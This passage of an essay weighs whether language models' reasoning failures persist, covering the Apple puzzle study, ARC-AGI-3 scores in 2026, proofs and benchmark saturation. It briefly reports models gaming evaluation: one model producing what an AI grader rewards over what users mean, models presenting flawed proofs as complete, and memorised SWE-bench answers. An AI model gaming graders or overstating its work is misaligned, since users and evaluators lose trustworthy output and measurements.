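On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models while writing less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds solved none. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it began to fail at eight disks, which take 255. It failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

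Two other findings seemed to count against the models. As the puzzles grew, the models wrote longer chains of reasoning, but they began to write less near the point of collapse, even though most were well below the 64,000-token limit. The drop was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers also gave the models complete algorithms for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that reasoning models have trouble following logical steps even when they don't have to find them.

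### The objections and Apple's replies

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and argues that the collapse came from the design of the tests. Lawsen says that Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of it.

The comment's clearest point is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The Apple team had included such cases and counted them as failures.

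Lawsen also points to limits on output. A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for about 6,400 moves. That is enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). When someone else repeated the experiment, a model wrote that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long.

The third objection is that writing out a long list of moves tests whether a model can keep going more than whether it can reason. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, however many disks there are. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and two other models wrote one with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens.

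In a revised version of their study, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusions. The models had already failed River Crossing at three pairs, which is solvable. In the Tower of Hanoi they collapsed at eight or nine disks, far below the output limit, and made their first wrong move early, typically at about move 40 of 255 with eight disks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up on the same two puzzles, describes these failures as broken rules, repeated positions and invalid sequences, which a model would not produce if it had merely stopped writing to save space.

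The Apple team compares the request for a program to a student complaining in a math exam that software can do the integral. The teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether the student understands. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are also so common that the models had probably seen some in training. This is a good reply to Lawsen's test with 15 disks, which a model could pass from memory.

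The comment has other weaknesses. Lawsen admits that the collapse comes well before the output limits and suggests instead that the models misjudge how much room they have. An earlier version assumed that a model had to repeat its whole list of moves at each step, which would have used up the output at about seven disks and explained the collapse. Lawsen withdrew the assumption after readers pointed out that the models didn't do this. The earlier version also got the number of tokens per move wrong. Lawsen ran too few trials of the program test for a reliable result, and the comment's reference to the Apple study gives the catalogue number of DeepSeek's paper on R1.

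Lawsen was right that some of the puzzles were impossible, but mostly wrong about the output limits. The objection to long lists of moves has held up better than the one about output limits.

### How small errors add up

Errors compound over a list of moves, as they do over a chain of reasoning. If the errors are independent, a model with accuracy p per move gets all n moves right with probability pⁿ. The table shows the chance of a perfect run in the Tower of Hanoi.

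| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares a model's chance of making them all without a mistake. A model with an 80% chance at one size has about a 64% chance with one more disk, then 41%, 17% and 3%. On a graph of accuracy against number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model is no worse at any single move.

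The figures for DeepSeek-R1 fit this pattern. It solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks, which implies about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, it would solve only 3% of attempts with nine disks, so the expected number of successes in 25 attempts is less than one. Shojaee and colleagues saw R1 collapse at nine disks. A model that makes one mistake in every 150 moves will also usually make its first mistake long before the end of a 1,023-move solution. The early errors are therefore good evidence against Lawsen's explanation that output limits caused the failures, but not against ordinary slips as the cause.

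The Apple team considered a version of this explanation and rejected it. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, and over thousands of tokens it might occasionally pick a bad one. The team turned the randomness off, and R1 still collapsed at eight disks. But a model without randomness still makes errors when the token it assigns the highest probability is wrong.

Slips don't explain every failure, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed within 50 moves with 12 disks, even though it could get through more than 100 with ten. River Crossing, the puzzle that caused the Apple team the most embarrassment, also gives their argument its best support. Its results are even harder to explain by slips, because the model usually went wrong by about the fourth of 11 crossings, and an error rate of 1% per move would very rarely cause that. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the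 models had seen few River Crossing puzzles of that size in training. If so, the models could repeat a familiar plan but had trouble making a new one, which is much closer to what the critics mean by a missing ability.

The study gives no human scores for any of the four puzzles. Many adults could solve the Tower of Hanoi with real disks, where they can see the current position and take their time, but it is much less clear that they could write down 1,023 moves without a mistake. So the study doesn't establish that models fail where people would succeed on the larger puzzles.

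### Slips when the plan is known

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed an experiment to separate planning from carrying out a plan (execution). They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to common five-letter words. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without written reasoning, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

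If accuracy per step stays constant at p, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors are independent and any error fails the task, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the length rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to 6,931. A short test would hardly show the improvement from 99% to 99.9%, even though it lets the model do tasks ten times as long.

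In practice, accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models handled a long record better, but errors in it still lowered their accuracy. When the researchers switched on written reasoning in the Qwen3 models, the errors no longer had this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

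Written reasoning also greatly lengthened the tasks that models could do in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers, while R1, which used it, managed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps with a success rate of at least 80%, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors are independent, GPT-5 made roughly one error in 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues caution that good results on such a simple task are necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient.

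Their account also explains why the Apple team's algorithm made no difference. The models followed a correct plan for the Tower of Hanoi for dozens of moves before they made a mistake, so they evidently had the algorithm already.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) went much further and solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. Each request to the model covers a single move. It contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The harness repeats the request until one answer has come up three more times than any other. It discards answers that are very long or badly formatted, because these are wrong more often.

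If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, its chance of winning by k votes is:

P(right answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If p is 99.9% and k is 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion votes. The chance of a perfect run of just over a million moves is then about 99.9%, compared with practically zero without voting. Voting helps only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times.

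Because people supplied the strategy and divided up the task, this result doesn't show whether the model could plan the solution alone. Meyerson and colleagues report, however, that language models suggest this strategy most often when nobody gives them one. Without having to write the whole solution in one go, a weaker model than those Apple tested solved a puzzle thousands of times longer. This is a very clear case of a failed test that did not show an inability to choose the right move.

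A critic can reasonably answer that staying accurate through a long task is an ability human-level AI will need, especially for paid work. But the critic then has to show that error rates will stay too high. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the best model of 2025 could already do tasks 18 times as long as one of its main competitors.

### The 2026 surveys of reasoning failures

Two surveys collect such failures from many studies. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) also covers reasoning methods. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorts the failures into three types: fundamental failures that come from how the models work, limitations in a particular field, and robustness problems, where a small change to the question changes the result.

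Some of the failures listed in the second survey also occur in people. Language models give too much weight to the first figure they see, and they answer differently when the same choice is worded differently. Psychologists documented both biases in people long ago. These failures matter to anyone who relies on a model's answers, but they don't support the premise that models fail tests that people pass.

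Other failed tests do support the view that models lack some reasoning abilities. Old information in a prompt interferes with newer updates much more for models than it does for people. GPT-4 had trouble with questions that young children can answer, such as what someone would expect to find in a box with the wrong label. Later models such as o1-mini pass many of these standard tests, but small changes to the questions can still make them fail. Models also do much worse than people at keeping track of what each person believes as a conversation develops. Their moral judgements may change when someone rewords a question or translates it.

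Song and colleagues call several of these failures fundamental and attribute them to the models' architecture or to their training in predicting the next word. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, since researchers usually infer the cause from wrong answers. The experiment with false totals is a reason for caution. The models tended to continue their own mistakes, as one would expect from training to continue text, but the same models stopped doing so when they wrote out their reasoning.

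The survey is more useful for deciding what to test in current models than for predicting what they will fail. For example, the newest model named in its discussion of beliefs and intentions is o1-mini, from 2024. The models of late 2026 still fail at some things, including many of the research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them. But the success rates don't show whether those failures come from poor reasoning or from other causes, such as a vague request, a missing file or, as with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, an unsuitable harness.

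## Whether the failures last

The critics' third premise is that present methods can't supply the abilities that models lack. If that is right, each new generation of models should show the same failures. The ARC-AGI puzzles are the best test of this, because François Chollet designed them to expose a missing ability and ARC Prize has published dated scores for many models. Mathematics and an old prediction by Yann LeCun are two more cases.

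### Puzzles that people find easy

Chollet published the first puzzles in 2019 with a definition of intelligence, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* summarises as efficiency in learning skills on unknown tasks. On this view, a machine can get any skill by memorising enough, so being good at something is not a sign of intelligence. QOSHE's *This new benchmark could expose AI’s biggest weakness* (2026) quotes Chollet's reason for preferring tasks that a child can do. If the most advanced systems fail at them, he says, "something really important is off".

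Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *ARC Prize 2025*. A puzzle shows at least two pairs of coloured grids, each with up to 30 rows and 30 columns. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might make shapes fall as if under gravity, or delete all but the largest shape. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, but people need only ideas that children typically learn before age four, such as objects and small numbers. ARC-AGI-2, released in early 2025, has the same format but harder rules.

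Two people who tried ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, two to ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two solved it. A puzzle that only two of ten people solved might therefore have qualified, so "easy for people" describes the first set better than the second.

By Chollet's account, language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 82.8% of 400 public puzzles, the programmer Simon Willison reported, and 91.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. The first run cost $6,677, or about $17 a puzzle. If the cost rose in proportion to the computing power, the second cost more than $1.1 million.

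Scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles, at 20 cents each. Among commercial models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 31% at 81 cents a puzzle. The company Poetiq raised this to 54%, at $31 a puzzle, with a harness that made the model improve its solution over several rounds. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed several models above 90%, led by GPT-6.2 with 95.8%.

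The results of the 2026 competition, published on 4 December, show that cheaper systems have improved a lot. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85%, the grand prize threshold, on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. Her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, says her system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

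### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the grids with 135 simple video games, which players have to work out without instructions. Later levels keep the earlier rules and add new ones. People with no preparation solved every game.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with a person:

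score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. If the AI needs 100, it scores 1%. Only actions that change the game count, so a model can think for any length of time without a penalty. ARC Prize planned to stop the AI at five times the human number of actions, where finishing a level would earn 4%. Later levels carry more weight.

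At launch, the human baseline came from the second-best of ten first-time players. In its September analysis, ARC Prize instead used the median of the players who finished the level, which is easier to beat.

Squaring the ratio makes changes in the score hard to interpret. A model that finished every level but took 3.6 times as many actions as a person would score just under 8%. Halving its actions would raise its score to about 31%, without solving any more levels. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports one critic's complaint that the method was designed to produce low scores. The penalty does lower scores, but the recordings of the first models show failures that would have lost points under almost any rule.

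### ARC-AGI-3 during 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best of four leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. Soon afterwards, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of two newer models and published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The most common failure was to notice what a button did without working out what it was for. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 saw that one action turned a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to paint the target. Both models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Frogger and wasted moves on the wrong rules. In another game, Opus passed the first level in 37 actions with a false theory of what clicking did, and the same theory ruined its attempt at the second.

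These failures look like good examples of a missing ability, since the models had the information they needed and failed to combine it. The table shows how the scores changed. The last column gives results from harnesses that use settings supplied by the model's developer.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Developer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
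| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list does not name the harness behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was presumably Anthropic's settings, since the standard harness gave 81.2%.

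After the July result, the blogger Alberto extended the trend in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and guessed that models would saturate the test by the end of the year. They did so in September with the developers' settings, but still had not by early December with the standard harness.

Opus 5's jump in July went beyond using fewer actions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it solved five games no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. It also turned the games into algebra, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do.

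GPT-6 Astra went further by inventing a compact notation for each game, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used the notation to record where the objects were, which controls moved them and its plan for the next moves. With OpenAI's settings, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games.

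People are still much cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817. The run used unpublished games, and 25 of the 135 games are public, so it covered at most 110 games and cost at least $171 per game on average. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game, before bonuses.

### The dispute over harnesses

The standard harness discards the model's reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes the model wrote. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the reasoning between actions and compresses older material when the record gets long. Switching to the adapter made far more difference to Astra's score than raising its reasoning effort did. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness at the highest reasoning effort, and 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to "none".

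Chollet has opposed special harnesses for good reason. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a harness by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The people who built the harness had evidently supplied much of the intelligence. But Chollet accepted OpenAI's method when it used two general settings to raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but allows settings that every customer can use and that OpenAI did not develop for the benchmark.

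Critics have two better complaints about the 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared this figure with Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, or roughly 99.9% with 38.3%. Either way, scores rose by more than 50 percentage points in eight weeks. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers object to the adapter because it is proprietary and rival developers can't use it. That makes it harder to rank companies, but it has little bearing on whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game.

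The score with the adapter is more informative for premise 3, because a person playing a game does not forget their train of thought whenever they press a button, and the adapter gives Astra no hints about the games. The lower score also measures something useful, since people often have to decide what to write down for later. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

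### What Chollet predicted and what he says now

In March, Chollet blamed the low scores on how the models work. In Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said they relied on memory and had very little ability to combine what they knew to understand something new. "It's the way the entire paradigm works", he said. He thought the games required small amounts of both cause-and-effect modeling and continual learning, which means building on experience after training.

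He also said in advance that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, Semafor reported. But he told Fast Company that even a near-perfect score would show only the right ingredients "at a very small scale", because a game takes minutes to learn, while people keep learning for decades.

Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after Astra's result, Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. This matches what Chollet said before the scores rose, though some people will see it as moving the goalposts. He was wrong about how long the failure would last. ARC Prize plans a fourth version of its benchmark for early 2027, which will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

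### Mathematics from failed proofs to the Riemann hypothesis

In early 2025, reasoning models often found the right answer to a competition problem but could seldom prove it. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, so the solutions could not have been in the training data. Human experts gave Gemini 2.5 Pro about 25% of the points and the other models less than 5%. The models' proofs skipped steps or relied on unproved claims, but the models usually presented them as complete solutions.

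Four months later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, with full proofs of five of the six problems. Neither system was on sale yet, and both probably used far more computing power than the models in the spring test. The group behind *Proof or Bluff?* gave the same problems to public models, and the best earned 31%, too little for a bronze medal. So the failure lasted longer in public models than in the companies' internal ones.

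Scores on FrontierMath rose similarly, but over a longer period. In 2024, o3 scored 25%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that model's score on Tier 4, the hardest set, as 98%, and ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* gives the more exact figure of 97.6%.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a proof that skipped a step would not have passed. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Alpöge guided the work, so the result doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. Critics in early 2025 could point to models that were unable to prove problems written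 for teenagers, and this proof came within 20 months.

Faisal reports that ARC Prize thinks the Riemann proof and a recent OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow used the same abilities as its ARC-AGI-3 games, including planning, memory and exploration.

### LeCun's object on a table

LeCun gave a simpler example in January 2022, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine putting an object on a table and then pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explained this, because it is too obvious to write down, so a model trained only on text would never learn it. He said that even a "GPT-5000" would fail.

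GPT-4 came out 14 months later and answered questions of this kind easily. LeCun's defenders can reply that his example might have been in the training data, since people discussed it widely online. That could explain a correct answer to the original question, but it is a poor explanation for why models can also answer correctly about a book on a tray or a cup on a moving cart.

The prediction failed because its first step was wrong. People seldom write that objects move with the table under them, but they often write about spilled drinks, trays and moving vehicles, and a model can infer the general fact from these. LeCun's wider argument, that physical skill requires more than text, does not depend on the example. A model can know that a cup will move with the table and still be unable to control a robot hand to pick it up.

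### Whether these cases are typical

Incorrect predictions are easy to find if one looks for them, and these three cases are famous partly because the critics were wrong. The table shows how long each failure lasted after publication.

| Failure | Published | Leading systems overcame it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | December 2024 | 5 years |
| Object on a pushed table | January 2022 | March 2023 | 14 months |
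| ARC-AGI-2 | Early 2025 | By March 2026, with harnesses | About a year |
| Olympiad proofs | March 2025 | July 2025, in unreleased systems | 4 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, developer's settings | March 2026 | September 2026 | Under 6 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | Not yet; best score 81.2% | Over 8 months so far |

Failures seem to disappear faster with each of the three ARC-AGI tests, partly because of how people choose tests. AI was bad at proofs long before March 2025, but the table counts time only from when the test appeared. Researchers also like to publish tests that are just beyond the best current models, and models can pass those fairly soon. The 2019 puzzles were much further out of reach, and they attracted less attention at first because models solved almost none of them.

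Once a failure becomes famous, companies have a reason to work on it. Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar games, though there is no evidence that it used the actual ones. The researcher Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, his private collection of puzzle games, which no company could have trained for. Opus 5 did clearly better than Opus 4.8 on Witness, but the improvement was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It scored about the same as Fable 5 and Kimi K3, although on ARC-AGI-3 it had scored roughly 30%, compared with roughly 20% for Fable-class models.

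A failure on a famous test will probably disappear sooner than similar failures that nobody is measuring, so a forecaster who looks only at the famous tests will expect too much progress. But the gains on Witness also weaken the critics' case, because at least some of the improvement carried over to games outside the benchmark.

A fairer test would start with a list of failures that somebody wrote down before knowing which would last. ARC Prize's spring analysis, which listed three common mistakes in the games, comes close. That September, Astra finished nearly every level in fewer actions than people, which it could hardly have done if it still made those mistakes regularly. However, all three mistakes were on the same benchmark, so this is closer to one success than three.

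### Larger models or new methods

Premise 3 is about present methods, so it matters whether the fixes came from making models larger or from finding new ways to build and use them. For LeCun's example, scale with some help from human feedback seems to have been enough, since GPT-4 was still a network trained mainly to predict text.

Larger models alone were not enough for ARC-AGI-1 and the olympiad. Four years of larger language models had barely raised the ARC-AGI-1 score. The improvement came from reinforcement learning on written reasoning, together with much more computing power for each question. Chollet and colleagues consider this as important as the invention and scaling of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Chollet had long argued that the field needed more than scale, as The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes, and on these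 puzzles he was right. A critic who accepted premise 3 in 2022 would have been correct about the methods of the time, but the failure ended two years later because the methods changed.

The cause of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is less clear. The companies have not explained it, and nobody has announced a new idea comparable to reasoning models. More training on game-like tasks and better handling of long records, both extensions of methods that existed in 2025, could account for much of it. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that AI still needed new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. Either companies found such an idea within months and did not disclose it, or this test did not require one.

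Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, sees the model's notation as vindication of his nearly decade-long campaign for AI that builds symbolic models of the world. He has a point that such models are useful for reasoning. But according to ARC Prize, Astra came up with the notation while it played, and no programmer wrote each game's rules into it. If OpenAI did not build a separate symbolic component, a neural network learned to do something Marcus thought it would need help with. Marcus says he can't tell how the system works and that the key question is how robust the ability is.

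Clever design can also replace much of a model's scale. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters that trained and answered the puzzles in a little over four hours on one chip. However, it was designed specifically for coloured grids and solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2.

The contrast is sharper on ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize lists 2.6% for Inkling 2 Small and 5.8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The team Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%. Its June entry had been a small open-source model that played by writing and running code. Competitors built their systems for this one test, so their scores are weak evidence of general ability. But given those scores, one model's weak result is poor evidence that models of its size can't do the task.

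### The failures that have lasted longest

The critics' oldest complaint, which Marcus has made since 1998, is that neural networks go wrong on material unlike their training data. This is still partly true. In July 2026, Opus 5 worked out the hidden rules of one Witness game before its first move, because the game used common mechanics. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a single odd game might be an isolated setback, and Astra's results two months later suggest that the weakness has shrunk. But researchers can still find examples of it in leading models.

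Another old failure is misunderstanding what the user wants. In January 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, largely because the original so often failed to follow instructions. Almost five years later, thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, solves extremely hard problems but is very bad at telling what the user is asking for. It is also very good at producing what an AI grader would reward, which may differ from what the user meant.

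Most of the failures that disappeared quickly were on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a finished game or a proof in Lean. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January that AI could already reliably automate tasks that had such a check and were covered well enough by the model's training data. No equivalent check exists for a user's intention or for good prose, and thezvi thinks that AI remains remarkably bad at writing. Marcus likewise expects Astra to do best where answers are verifiable and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended work.

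Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for tasks that are hard to score. Even there, a long history of failure does not prove that present methods can't succeed. thezvi had thought that AI's trouble with users' wishes was over, and was surprised when it returned in GPT-6.2 Astra. If earlier models had mostly overcome the problem, its return is stronger evidence about how OpenAI trained this model than about the limits of present methods.

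## What a saturated benchmark proves

Defenders of early dates argue that the sceptics must be wrong because models keep beating benchmarks, including ARC-AGI, FrontierMath and many less famous tests. This is partly right. When models get nearly everything on a test right, its tasks are no longer an obstacle to human-level AI, and critics can no longer cite them as evidence that models fail where people pass.

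A critic who took a low score as a sign that a model lacked some wider ability would be inconsistent to say that a high score means nothing. But a model can get a high score without having that ability. The answers may be in its training data, or its developers may have trained it for the test. The testers may have picked tasks because they are easy to score, or the test may not measure the ability it is named after. Researchers can check for each of these problems, so a critic who cites one to dismiss a high score should show that it applies.

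### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 widely used text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. This does not mean that AI has mastered 29 of them. Their index measures only how close together the best models are:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the first and fifth models, and SE is the standard error of the difference. The researchers calculate SE from the square root of the number of questions to stop very large tests from dominating. S runs from 0 to 1, and they call anything above 0.9 very high.

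The first results on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work, show how misleading a high saturation index (S) can be. The top five agents scored between 1.3% and 2.5% on 230 projects, which gives an S of about 0.94. That counts as very high saturation, although the agents failed almost every project. Akhtar and colleagues call such cases stagnation and warn against treating them as solved. They accept that saturation near the top of a valid test can show real mastery.

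### Answers in the training data

Researchers call this problem contamination, and SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented case. It consists of 500 problems from public software projects, each with a known fix. The model reads a description of the fault and changes the code, and a program then runs hidden tests on the result.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for memorization in which GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem's wording. Google's model did so for one problem from the identification number alone.

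GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the option from the software's release notes.

The benchmark also had faults that made scores too low. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. Because the flawed problems made up about 16% of the benchmark, a model without inside knowledge would have struggled to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. By then, neither the high scores nor the remaining failures were good evidence about programming skill.

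Contamination affects some benchmarks less than others. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes some questions from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, and keeps others private. If models had learned the published answers, they should score higher on those questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that 86 models scored, on average, 0.2 points higher on the private questions.

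### Training aimed at the test

Developers can raise a score without seeing the questions if they train a model on similar ones. Cognizant's very small model for ARC-AGI is an extreme example. It scored 76% on the first version of the test, but this was not evidence that it could do anything except solve puzzles with coloured grids.

The evidence is less direct for leading models because companies seldom publish what they train on. Claude Opus 5's uneven gains on ARC-AGI-3 and the private Witness games are consistent with such training but do not prove it.

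*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen even when nobody means to cheat. If many researchers try to improve the same score, they keep the methods that suit that test. For example, researchers sorted models' mistakes on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K into types and used the results to guide improvements in later models. This may well have made the models better at mathematics in general, but it helps most with the mistakes that GSM8K reveals.

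Keeping questions secret offers little protection against this. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 56 public benchmarks and four private ones, though four are too few to be conclusive. They also found that 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That trend is not statistically significant, and general improvement in models would also produce it, so we can't use it to tell how much of the rise comes from targeted training.

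### Tasks that are easy to score

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 81% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program checks whether the model's answer is identical to the stored one. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released on their own, so these percentages may not hold for newer benchmarks.

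The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest that AI companies often use as a benchmark, is very easy to score because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Pupils sit it without calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that success on such problems does not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

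A program that compares three-digit answers also doesn't check whether the model could justify them. In spring 2025, olympiad proofs written by models showed that a model could score high on the AIME and still be almost unable to write a proof.

The way reasoning models are trained makes this bias worse, because they improve fastest on the kinds of task that are easiest to score. A long list of saturated benchmarks will therefore overstate progress on work that has no answer key.

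### Tests that measure something else

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things they can't observe directly, such as personality, and reasoning can't be observed directly either. Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the benchmarks came with any evidence that they were valid.

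GSM8K's creators presented it as a way to probe informal reasoning, but a model also needs reading comprehension and arithmetic to do well on it. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics and see a problem only when people treat the result as a measure of logical reasoning. The puzzle about the small kiwis illustrates this problem, since o1-preview's near-perfect score on ordinary GSM8K questions did not establish that it could reliably ignore irrelevant facts.

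Poor validity weakens the critics' case as well. If a benchmark does not measure reasoning, a model that fails it may still be able to reason.

### Freelance projects

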